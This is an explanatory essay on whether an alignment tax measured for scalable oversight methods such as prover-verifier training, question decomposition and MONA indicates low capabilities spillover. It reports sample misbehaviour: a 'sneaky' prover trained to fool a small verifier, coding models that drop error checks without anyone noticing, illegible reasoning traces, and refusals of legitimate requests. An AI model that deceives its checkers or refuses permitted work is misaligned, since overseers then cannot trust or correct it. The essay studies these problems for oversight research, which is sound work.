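# Whether a Measured Alignment Tax Shows That an Oversight Method Has Low Capabilities Spillover

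## What an alignment tax is and why it is read as a sign of low spillover

An alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computation needed to align an artificial intelligence (AI) system, plus any performance lost by aligning it. A system is aligned, roughly, when it does what its developers and users intend. This definition of the tax follows the entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With a maximal tax, alignment would remove all of the system's performance, and people would have to choose between an unaligned system and no system. Actual methods presumably lie somewhere in between. According to *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), the intuition behind the term is that aligning a model may require constraining its behaviour,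 and a constrained model may lose some capability.

### Oversight methods and why they can cost accuracy

An oversight method is a way of training, prompting or checking an AI system so that weaker judges, either people or smaller models, can tell whether its work is right. These methods become more necessary as models take on work that their supervisors cannot easily check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes the field as the study of techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones, for example by having several capable systems debate each other. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most existing protocols split a hard-to-supervise task into subtasks. In factored decomposition, a model answers each subquestion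 in a separate context, so that a judge can look at the pieces one at a time. Other methods train one model, the prover, to write solutions that a usually smaller model, the verifier, can judge correctly. Others try to keep a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, readable enough for a monitor to use.

Rewarding a model for answers that a judge can check could make its answers worse. Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a large program, and the best fix relies on an interaction between a dozen files that a reviewer would need days to trace. If training also rewards fixes that a reviewer can confirm in a few minutes, it will push the model towards a plainer fix, which may work less often. The answers a judge can check are a subset of those the model could give, so the best checkable answer can be no better than the best answer overall. Decomposition could also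 make answers worse, because a model that answers one subquestion in isolation cannot use what the rest of the problem would have revealed.

However, the point about subsets concerns the best possible answers, which real models do not find. Making a model write out its steps might help it, so whether an oversight method carries a tax, and how large a tax, has to be measured. The size can also depend on how much care the researchers take. In one experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a small open model trained with an extra reward for monitorable reasoning sometimes passed fewer tasks than it did without that reward, and careful tuning mostly removed the loss.

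### Leike's three taxes and the price in compute

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separated three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax exists when the aligned model performs worse on a given capability than the unaligned pretrained model, so the same method may have a tax on one test and none on another. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, which makes the tax negative. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researcher time, compute and pay for the people who give feedback. His rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what its parent model GPT-3 had cost to develop. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took about nine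 months. By the time he wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

Experiments on oversight methods mostly report the first of these, the performance tax, which is what "tax" means from here on unless qualified. The natural baseline for an oversight method is a version of the system trained or run without it. Researchers call the loss a legibility tax when it comes from making solutions easy to check.

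A loss of a few points of accuracy is hard to value, so Leike proposes converting it into inference compute, the computation used to answer queries rather than to train the model. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to raise its performance from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N answers and the system keeps the one that scores best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to catch up uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

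Leike's second example contains a slip. He supposes that the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks and calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%, but by his own definition only the extra compute counts. If each answer takes one unit of compute, 90% of the tasks take one unit and 10% take four, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 units and the tax is 30%. In general, needing best-of-N on a fraction f of tasks gives a tax of f × (N − 1). The same multiplication that gives 40% would make "always best-of-2" a 200% tax, which contradicts his first example. The 40% would be right if the system threw away a first answer and then drew four new ones, but there is no obvious reason to do that. Elsewhere in the post he applies his definition correctly, calculating that a 1,000% tax on alignment work that would otherwise cost 1% of a system's development budget brings the cost to 11%. None of his conclusions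 depends on the slip.

Converting the tax into compute assumes that more sampling can recover the lost performance, an assumption that matters particularly for oversight methods. If training has left the model unable to produce certain solutions, or if nothing can pick out the best of the N answers, no finite amount of compute closes the gap.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applies a similar idea to monitoring reasoning traces. It compares a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons at length. The smaller model can reach comparable capability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of capability, because the large model could have used the same additional compute to reason for longer and got slightly better results.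 Choosing the smaller model can therefore appear to require more compute or to reduce capability, depending on whether the two models are compared at similar capability or equal compute.

### Capabilities spillover

Capabilities spillover is the contribution that oversight research makes to the general abilities of AI systems built by any developer. Many safety researchers want to keep it small, because work meant to make AI safer would otherwise speed up the development of systems that nobody can yet control.

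*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the best-known practical advice on capabilities spillover, which it calls "capabilities externalities". Its examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision making. In a hypothetical case, a researcher starts from model A and wants to improve a safety metric. Model B scores better on that metric but is otherwise no more capable, while model C scores better and is also more capable in general. Model B more clearly improves safety. The effect of model C is uncertain, because a more intelligent system can avoid more failures but can also do more damage.

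Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend that researchers measure both how much their method improves the safety goal and how it affects correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. The aim is differential progress, meaning that safety improves relative to capabilities. More cautious researchers can also check that the improvement is approximately orthogonal to general capabilities, meaning that it leaves them roughly unchanged. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) restates this advice, recommending that safety researchers concentrate on safety properties that do not arise from general capabilities anyway.

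A method with a performance tax easily passes this test, because it lowers general capability and the cautious standard requires only that capability not rise. But the test measures only the model to which the method is applied. Spillover as defined above also includes what other people later do with the research, perhaps without ever using the method as published. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which could include this later work, but the benchmark comparison they propose doesn't measure it.

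### The inference and who makes it

The inference at issue is short: the method lowers accuracy, so research on it feeds capability progress less.

Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest to stating the inference from an alignment tax to low spillover. Their paper includes a questionnaire that researchers can use to assess their own work, with several completed examples. One covers adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. (This is not an oversight method, but the same reasoning would apply to one.) To the question of how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, they answer that the method reduces accuracy on unaltered images and considerably raises training costs, that vulnerability to such attacks is a security concern, and that the work thus "directly improves the safety-capabilities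 balance".

The next question is how the work might hasten capabilities. They repeat that the method reduces capabilities, then add that other research on adversarial training has improved the overall performance of pretrained language models. They regard this as a one-off gain with limited potential and as outside the paper under review. That is a fair way to assess a single paper, but the completed questionnaire contains both the inference from an alignment tax to low spillover and an exception to it, since adversarial training reduced capabilities in one setting and improved them in another.

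In 2022, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks published a list of open problems, as part of a series of posts on what they call pragmatic AI safety, and rated each problem for capabilities externalities. In their entry on adversarial robustness, they write that externalities are easy to avoid for image models, mainly because nearly all methods fail to improve general capabilities. As a secondary reason, they add that adversarial training "currently dramatically reduces" ordinary accuracy. They report a more mixed picture for language models, where adversarial examples written by people do seem to improve general capabilities. They infer low externalities from reduced capabilities more directly in their entry on power-averseness, the aim of training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. They write that this would harm general capabilities by default, and that externalities are therefore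 "avoided by default". There was no tax to measure at that point, because hardly anyone had worked on the problem.

Woodside and Hendrycks argue differently about transparency research, which is nearer to oversight. They quote the statistician Leo Breiman on the conflict between accuracy and interpretability, but their reason for rating the externalities as low is that insights from transparency research had not helped anyone improve models. How other researchers used the findings is much more direct evidence about spillover than an accuracy score is.

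None of these authors defends a general rule that taxed methods have low spillover. But a reader can easily infer one from such passages and apply it to oversight research, where a measured cost is often the only number available. Casper and colleagues, who discuss scalable oversight specifically, instead warn that its techniques "are not uniquely useful for safety" and that developers could use them to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

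### Why the inference is tempting

Much of the appeal comes from an argument about adoption. If developers will not use a taxed method, it cannot make their models stronger, at least not by direct adoption, in which they use the published method unchanged. Leike reasons that customers who care about capability X will move to a competitor whose model does better on X, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, although he cautions that the products differed in other ways too. The record so far is consistent with this argument. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in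 production, though the reason may be that the protocols are not ready rather than that they carry a tax.

The blog post *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) disputes the adoption argument. It argues that capability is not a single quantity, so developers can constrain some aspects of a system without affecting others, and that these constraints often make the system economically valuable. Leike makes an exception to the adoption argument for AI systems that do alignment research. These systems do not compete for customers, so he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

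The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as LessWrong summarises him, distinguishes between paying an alignment tax and doing research to reduce it. A tax that deters developers from using a method also gives researchers a reason to reduce that tax, and their work may produce findings useful well beyond the method.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* cites reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Developers adopted RLHF widely because it improved performance as well as safety. A method that worsens performance could still spread, though the RLHF example may seem to suggest otherwise. Even if every method that improves performance has high spillover, some methods that reduce performance could have high spillover by another route.

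### A strong and a weak form

The claim that a measured alignment tax indicates low spillover has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, a measured tax shows that research on the method has low spillover, which requires P(low spillover | tax) to be close to 1. In the weak form, a measured tax only makes low spillover more likely than it was before the measurement, which requires P(low spillover | tax) to be greater than P(low spillover).

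A clear case of a method with a measured tax and large spillover would show that the strong form does not always hold. It would not refute the weak form, which depends on whether taxes are more common among methods with low spillover than among methods with high spillover. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all oversight methods have low spillover, and that researchers measure a tax in 80% of those and in 60% of the rest. A measured tax then raises the probability of low spillover from 50% to about 57%. If the two rates were equal, a measured tax would give no information about spillover, and if high-spillover methods showed a tax more often, it would be evidence of high spillover.

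## The steps the argument needs

Direct adoption, where developers use the published method as it stands, is only one of three channels through which research on an oversight method can contribute to general AI capabilities. In follow-up research, other people try to remove the method's tax and learn something along the way that is useful elsewhere. The remaining channel is by-products: the work can yield something besides the overseen model, such as a trained verifier or a collection of readable solutions, which people then put to other uses. If D, F and B are the contributions of direct adoption, follow-up research and by-products, each compared with a world in which nobody had done the research, then total spillover is

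S = D + F + B

Learning that a method carries a tax changes the expected total by the sum of the changes in its parts:

E[S | tax] − E[S] = (E[D | tax] − E[D]) + (E[F | tax] − E[F]) + (E[B | tax] − E[B])

A measured tax plausibly reduces direct adoption, because developers have less reason to use a method that makes their models worse. But it doesn't show whether the expected contributions to capabilities from follow-up research and by-products fall, stay the same or rise. To conclude that total spillover is low, the argument needs further premises about those two channels, or a reason to think they are small anyway.

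### What a tax implies about follow-up research and by-products

An alignment tax would lower the expected contribution of follow-up research to capabilities if methods with a tax attracted less of that research, or if the research produced findings that helped only with the method itself.

Taxed methods may not attract less follow-up work, since the tax itself gives researchers a reason to do some. According to *What is an alignment tax?*, Christiano proposes reducing the tax by advancing algorithms that are already alignable, or by making existing algorithms more alignable, until developers would be willing to accept what remains. Either approach produces a better algorithm, which may interest people who don't care about oversight.

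Whether the findings apply only to the method depends on what the open problem is. In the comments on *research directions open phil wants to fund in technical ai*, a 2025 guide from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, someone who works on MONA says that it does impose an alignment tax. MONA is a training method that rewards each step of a long task according to an overseer's approval of that step. The commenter thinks the biggest open question is how to provide the approval so that the model performs well. Nobody seemed to have tried to answer it, but the commenter would be surprised if the work produced no generalisable lessons. This is only an expectation, though a reasonable one, since anyone who trains a model on long tasks has to decide which intermediate steps to reward.

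*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, describes a finding that spread. The prompt "let's think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers from existing models. The post argues that it worked across many domains and led to today's reasoning models. A critic replies that this is something of an exception, since capabilities researchers report that training on one kind of task at a small scale typically doesn't carry over very far. But the critic grants that techniques generalise by default, unlike narrower contributions such as datasets. Most oversight research produces techniques, so the concession matters more here than the objection. However, the prompt did not carry a performance tax, so the case shows only that follow-up research can matter a great deal, not how often it matters for taxed methods.

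A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a method that would have an alignment tax but could also improve capabilities. An AI agent could think through the consequences of each action before taking it. Checking the ethical consequences as well as the cost and chance of success would take slightly longer, so the safety version would have a small tax. But the two versions share almost all their machinery, so a developer could keep the part that predicts consequences, drop the ethical check, and get a better agent with almost no additional design work. Comparing that agent with the safety version would measure the tax but not what the research contributed to both.

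For by-products such as the verifier or the set of solutions, the missing premise is that they are less useful to others when the overseen model, the prover, is less accurate. There is no general reason to expect this, because the tax measures only the prover's loss of accuracy, not the verifier's accuracy. A good verifier could pick the best of N answers from a model that never went through oversight training and so lost no accuracy to it. If training the prover harder against the verifier makes the prover worse and the verifier better, a larger tax could even go with a more useful verifier.

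*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a post from 2023, draws a distinction that fits these channels fairly well. Some alignment research is inherently dual-use, because getting an AI system to do what people want is commercially valuable. Other research becomes dual-use when someone takes an intermediate result and ignores the rest of the plan. The post's example is robustness to unusual inputs, which a researcher might need for an alignment strategy and someone else might use to extend a model's abilities to new domains. The post treats alignment research that makes existing products 5% better as less worrying than research that helps unlock entirely new capabilities. A performance tax measures the first kind of effect, since it records how much better or worse an existing kind of model does with the method.

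### What must hold even for direct adoption

A measured tax is evidence about direct adoption only if the experiment resembles the choice a developer faces. The tasks have to be ones developers care about, the model has to be close to the scale they work at, and the baseline has to be what they would otherwise run.

The commenter who works on MONA gives a hypothetical case in which the choice of task affects the measured tax. Ordinary reinforcement learning might produce a coding model that omits error-checking code because the program then runs faster. Nobody notices during training, and when errors appear later, people attribute them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. A model trained with MONA might never learn to do this, and a developer who traced bugs to their source would find that its code caused fewer of them. But on a benchmark that rewards fast programs, the MONA model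 would do worse, and an experimenter would report an alignment tax on the method that the developer had good reason to prefer.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge explains that customers often give up some generality for reliability, so a constraint that taxes one ability can still make a system more valuable. This seems particularly relevant to oversight, since a company whose engineers must approve every change to its software may prefer a model that solves slightly fewer problems but writes changes they can review quickly. Leike reports that InstructGPT's scores on some standard benchmarks fell, but most customers preferred it to pretrained models of similar size. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* he treats this as a negative tax on usability that the benchmarks did not capture. Benchmarks can also understate the tax, for example by missing a model's refusals of legitimate requests.

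The sign of an alignment tax can change with model size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 result from Anthropic, in which alignment training lowered the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and improved those of larger ones. This result covers one family of methods at one company, so it doesn't establish that taxes generally vanish as models grow. A legibility tax could plausibly grow if the prover gets larger while the verifier stays the same size, and the gap widens between what the prover can write and what the verifier can follow. Either possibility makes it risky to extrapolate from a small model. The commenter on MONA thought in 2025 that debate between models did not work yet, and that the main bottleneck might be the models' capability. The commenter compared debate to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which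 they thought had delivered little until about 2024 for the same reason.

The baseline used to measure a tax may differ from the alternative developers would have in practice. Measuring a tax requires knowing which answers are right, so oversight experiments tend to use tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics. On such tasks, an oversight method has to compete with simply rewarding correct final answers. But oversight methods are meant for tasks that have no answer key. Leike expects that once models can do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will want AI-assisted evaluation to train them. The alternative would then be feedback from people who can't tell good work from bad, and a method that scores three points lower than training with an answer key might easily beat that feedback. In that case, a prediction of the developer's decision based on the measured tax would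 be wrong, and the method would spill over by direct adoption in the very setting it was designed for.

The baseline can also mislead in the opposite direction. As another comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out, what matters is whether the method is a cost-effective way to gain capability. If a developer can get a larger improvement by spending the same money elsewhere, it may ignore a method that would have improved its models. Whether a method has a measured tax therefore doesn't determine whether developers will use it.

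All of this assumes that developers choose methods for performance, which they mostly have reason to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies may invest too little in preventing harms from AI because many of those harms fall on third parties, and that competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety. But it also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on how effective these are in the long term. If a developer accepted a taxed oversight method for safety's sake, its model would be weaker on the taxed tasks, so this would not ordinarily count as spillover. It might count indirectly if better oversight made the developer willing to release a more capable model than it otherwise would have.

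### The inference at its strongest

The best case for the inference relies more on developers' incentives than on any particular benchmark. Developers look hard for anything that improves their models, so they would find and use an oversight method that helped and skip one that didn't. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's guide makes a version of this argument, with low confidence, about methods such as debate and rewarding a model's process instead of its results. The commenter argues that labs may use such techniques anyway if they improve capabilities, because the techniques are easy to find, and otherwise won't use them, because the case that they reduce risk is weak. The MONA researcher's assessment supports the claim that labs will skip methods that don't improve capabilities. The researcher says MONA could go into production almost immediately, but there is no point in using it while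 methods with a lower alignment tax achieve good enough alignment. Leike adds that the incentive doesn't depend on competition, since even a company without rivals earns less from a worse model.

The argument can be extended to follow-up research. A comment on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* predicts that as models get more competent, capabilities researchers will mainly look for training techniques that work beyond human ability. They would then discover whatever was useful in oversight research on their own, and safety researchers would have added little.

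However, this extension doesn't use the tax. If capabilities researchers will discover everything useful anyway, then research on untaxed methods also has little spillover, and measuring a tax adds no evidence. The extension implies that nearly all safety research has low spillover, whatever it measures. How much such research speeds up AI overall is a separate question, on which estimates differ widely.

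It is also not obvious that capabilities researchers find everything. Cameron D.'s *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (2026) rejects the argument that these researchers have already thought about such questions more deeply than safety researchers have. One objection is that some questions have a large "surface area", with many interlocking parts and many plausible lines of attack, so a head start doesn't guarantee that someone has tried them all. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects to the related excuse that work which pushes capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same, and argues that the downsides are much higher than they may appear. In the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic criticizes the claim that more capabilities researchers would have been working on RLHF if it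 had been a commercial bottleneck, calling it an efficiency argument.

The incentive argument also assumes that developers can tell which methods would help them. The MONA researcher doubts this for debate, and would weakly bet against capabilities researchers getting it to work by themselves. Debate involves many fiddly design decisions, and testing alternatives is expensive because it requires training several models against each other. Similarly, a developer's first attempt at MONA would probably perform badly, and a version that researchers had refined over several rounds would do much better. After this exchange, the original commenter added a note conceding that the comment was at least somewhat wrong. If first versions are usually bad, then a tax measured on a first version is weak evidence of whether developers will eventually want the method.

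### The adoption dilemma

If the incentive argument is right and developers avoid methods that carry a tax, then the tax prevents spillover through direct adoption, but it also prevents the method from making any deployed system safer. For the method to do any good, someone has to reduce the tax until developers will use it, and that work may spill over into capabilities.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* says that scalable oversight "does in fact look mostly like capabilities research". It argues that people should train AI systems only for tasks that people can competently judge, so methods for overseeing harder tasks mostly extend what AI can do. One can see the overlap without accepting that premise. A reply to the post says that safety research that doesn't advance capabilities exists but has many restrictions, mainly that it has little connection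 to machine learning. Oversight research is closely connected to machine learning.

*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a similar problem for people who want to improve the abilities that AI systems need for alignment research. It is hard to believe together that the research is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that others have already found all the easy capability gains. A critic answers that some skills overlap less than the post supposes. For example, someone could make a model much better at Ainu, a language with few living speakers, without making it any better at ethics debates in general. That answer works better for a narrow skill than for an oversight method, because getting a model to produce correct solutions that a weaker judge can check, without losing accuracy, would be useful almost anywhere that people pay for correct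 solutions.

One way out of the dilemma is to use the method despite its tax. Regulators could require it, so that every developer faces the same tax, or a developer could use it for internal alignment research, where Leike thinks a large tax might be acceptable. The method would then provide safety without anyone having removed the tax. Another possibility is that the work needed to remove a particular tax is so specific to the method that it helps with nothing else. Showing this for a given method requires looking at how researchers reduced the tax, and measuring its original size doesn't help.

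A third possibility is to accept some spillover and ask whether the safety gained is worth it. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends this. It argues that most current alignment techniques somewhat shorten the time to powerful AI and somewhat improve the chance of a good outcome, so labeling a technique as either safety or capabilities work loses the important information. On this view, a tax is a weak reason to favor a line of research. It reduces spillover through direct adoption, but it also reduces the safety benefit, because fewer systems use the method. If follow-up research and by-products still spill over, a heavily taxed method that nobody uses can have a worse ratio of safety benefit to spillover than an untaxed method that everybody uses, even if the untaxed method has more total spillover.

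### How far a tax should move the estimate

None of this makes a tax irrelevant, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 30% of oversight methods have high spillover, and that researchers measure a tax for 40% of those and for 70% of the rest. Out of 100 methods, 30 have high spillover, and 12 of these show a tax. Of the 70 with low spillover, 49 show a tax. So 61 methods show a tax and 12 of them have high spillover:

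P(high spillover | tax) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 20%

In this example, seeing a tax is evidence against high spillover, but it lowers the probability only from 30% to about 20%. Finding no tax would be more informative, since it would raise the probability to 0.18 / 0.39, or about 46%.

The 40% can be broken down by channel. Suppose half of the high-spillover methods spill over through direct adoption and half through follow-up research or by-products. Methods that developers want to use unchanged should rarely show a tax, perhaps 10% of the time, when the experimenter has used the wrong tasks, scale or baseline. If a tax is unrelated to follow-up research and by-products, methods that spill over in those ways will show one as often as low-spillover methods do, 70% of the time. The average of 10% and 70% is 40%. Changing only the share that spills over through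 direct adoption gives the following.

| Share of high-spillover methods that spill over through direct adoption | Share of high-spillover methods that show a tax | Probability of high spillover after seeing a tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 6% |
| 75% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 25% | 55% | 25% |
| 0% | 70% | 30% |

If all large spillovers come from direct adoption, a tax is strong evidence of low spillover and nearly justifies the strong form of the inference. If none do, the tax provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 30%. People may therefore agree about every measurement but disagree about what a tax shows, because they disagree about which channel matters most.

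A measured tax is also weaker evidence if the experiments are a poor guide to adoption. If 85% of high-spillover methods and 95% of the others show a tax in their first version, seeing a tax lowers the probability of high spillover only from 30% to 28%. And if taxes attract follow-up research that spills over, high-spillover methods might show a tax more often than the others. If the rates were 80% for high-spillover methods and 70% for the others, seeing a tax would raise the probability to 33%.

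The result also depends on the starting probability that the method has high spillover. If 40% of high-spillover methods and 70% of low-spillover methods show a tax, as originally assumed, measuring a tax lowers a starting probability of 10% to 6%, and one of 60% to 46%. The claim that capabilities researchers find everything useful by themselves is an argument for starting low. With the 70% rate unchanged, a tax alone could lower the probability from 30% to 5% only if fewer than about 9% of high-spillover methods showed one. Even the top row of the table, where every large spillover comes from direct adoption, doesn't quite meet that requirement.

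## Experiments that measured the cost of legibility training and question decomposition

How often oversight methods show a tax depends partly on what researchers compare them with, and the published experiments made quite different comparisons. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic prompted a model to split questions into subquestions. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. Most later work concerns the tax from keeping reasoning traces monitorable. All of these studies compared the accuracy or compute of two or more systems, and none measured spillover.

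### Training a prover against a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a large model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

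Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that stay checkable while accuracy improves. They define checkability as completeness and soundness. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those a prover of the same kind writes to fool it. They prove that if a prover could be any function from problems to solutions, both properties would hold exactly when their training game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as it can. Real models don't meet that condition, so the theorem motivates the training method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

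The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family and had some light training on maths text. The verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to the standard training set and gave half of the combined set to each model, so that the two never trained on the same question.

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution a and an incorrect solution b, the loss is −log σ(V(a) − V(b)), where V is the verifier's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A small additional penalty keeps the scores near zero.
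2. The prover practises with reinforcement learning in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions go into the next round's training data for the verifier, so a trick that fooled one verifier is less likely to fool the next. Both models return to their original weights, and only the data carries over.

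The reward's design may explain part of the tax. Kirchner and colleagues compute V′ by subtracting the average verifier score for a batch of solutions to one problem from each solution's score. A solution with V′ below zero gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution with V′ above zero gets V′ if it suits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ if it doesn't. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores slightly below average therefore gets −1, while a wrong solution with V′ = 0.5 gets only −0.5. Training will sometimes favour a persuasive wrong answer over an unpersuasive right one, which probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The researchers chose this reward because it puts convincingness first. They also tried one that gave every wrong solution the same low score, but with that reward the sneaky prover didn't consistently take longer to fool the verifier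 in later rounds.

The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model did when trained only for correctness. In the paper's plots, it reaches roughly 60%, against roughly 80% for correctness-only training, which implies that both started from about 40%. The tax is about 20 percentage points relative to correctness-only training, but there is no tax relative to the model before any reinforcement learning, because accuracy rose by about 20 points.

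To find out whether the solutions were easier for people to check, the researchers gave them to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. They discarded the work of four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected almost 16,000 judgements in all. By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model. No person had rated solutions for clarity during training, so a small model was a usable substitute for people with little time. However, the contractors saw only problems for which a model had produced both correct and incorrect solutions. In each round, this excluded about a third of the problems, because all 128 attempts were right or all were wrong. The human results therefore leave out the problems that were easiest and hardest for the prover.

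That third of problems also matters for converting the tax into compute, as Leike proposes. Suppose the attempts at a problem were independent and a correct one could always be identified. Two attempts at 60% would succeed 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, so doubling the inference compute would more than close the gap, and the tax would be at most 100%. But if the prover gets some problems right every time and others wrong every time, its attempts are far from independent, and additional samples would recover less accuracy than this calculation suggests. Kirchner and colleagues don't make the conversion themselves.

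The researchers warn that the measured trade-off "may be overly pessimistic", because their method uses the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggest training one model for accuracy and a second to turn its working into a proof that people can follow, which is similar to the decoupled prover-verifier game that other researchers later tried. Two other features of the experiment may have inflated the tax. First, the helpful and sneaky provers were one model with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, possibly because training the sneaky role also pushed the shared weights towards wrong answers. Second, the researchers tuned few of the training settings.

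Other features of the experiment may have made the tax look smaller than it would be elsewhere. It used only one dataset, of grade-school problems, which have fairly standard solutions that are easy to write out clearly. The method also requires training problems with known correct answers, so the result doesn't show how it would do on tasks without an answer key.

The size of the verifier also affected the outcome. Results were similar for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues can't exclude badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect some verifiers are too limited to check the work.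 If so, the 20-point figure applies to one particular gap in size between the models, and a much wider gap could make the method fail altogether. The same training also made the verifier harder to fool.

### Splitting questions into subquestions

The Anthropic experiment involved no training, so its tax comes from the prompting method. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how a model actually reached its answer. A judge who reads unfaithful reasoning may approve an answer that the model reached for some other reason.

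The question decomposition experiments compared three ways of prompting one model, an RLHF-trained version of the base model behind Claude 1.3. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another in the same context. In factored decomposition, it answers the subquestions in separate contexts, then uses the collected answers to answer the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed and compares the dates. If one subquestion depends on the answer to another, the model fills in that answer and continues until it can answer the original question.

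The test had 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by three measures of faithfulness.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
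| HotpotQA | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that change after a mistake enters the reasoning (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

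Factored decomposition has a tax of 4.2 points relative to chain of thought. Writing subquestions accounts for 0.4 points of this, and answering them in separate contexts accounts for the other 3.8. With 1,200 questions, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is roughly 1.5 points, so the 4.2 probably isn't noise, but the 0.4 could easily be. Separate contexts keep out both misleading and useful parts of the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without their context, then repeated them instead of fixing them.

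As with the prover, the sign of the tax depends on the baseline. Factored decomposition did 2.1 points better on average than showing the model worked examples and asking for an answer directly, and 9.0 points better than simply asking the question. On OpenBookQA, it did 2.3 points worse than the worked examples. Using either direct-answer method as the baseline would therefore have shown an average gain. But the accuracy scores don't account for the compute used by the additional model calls that separate contexts require.

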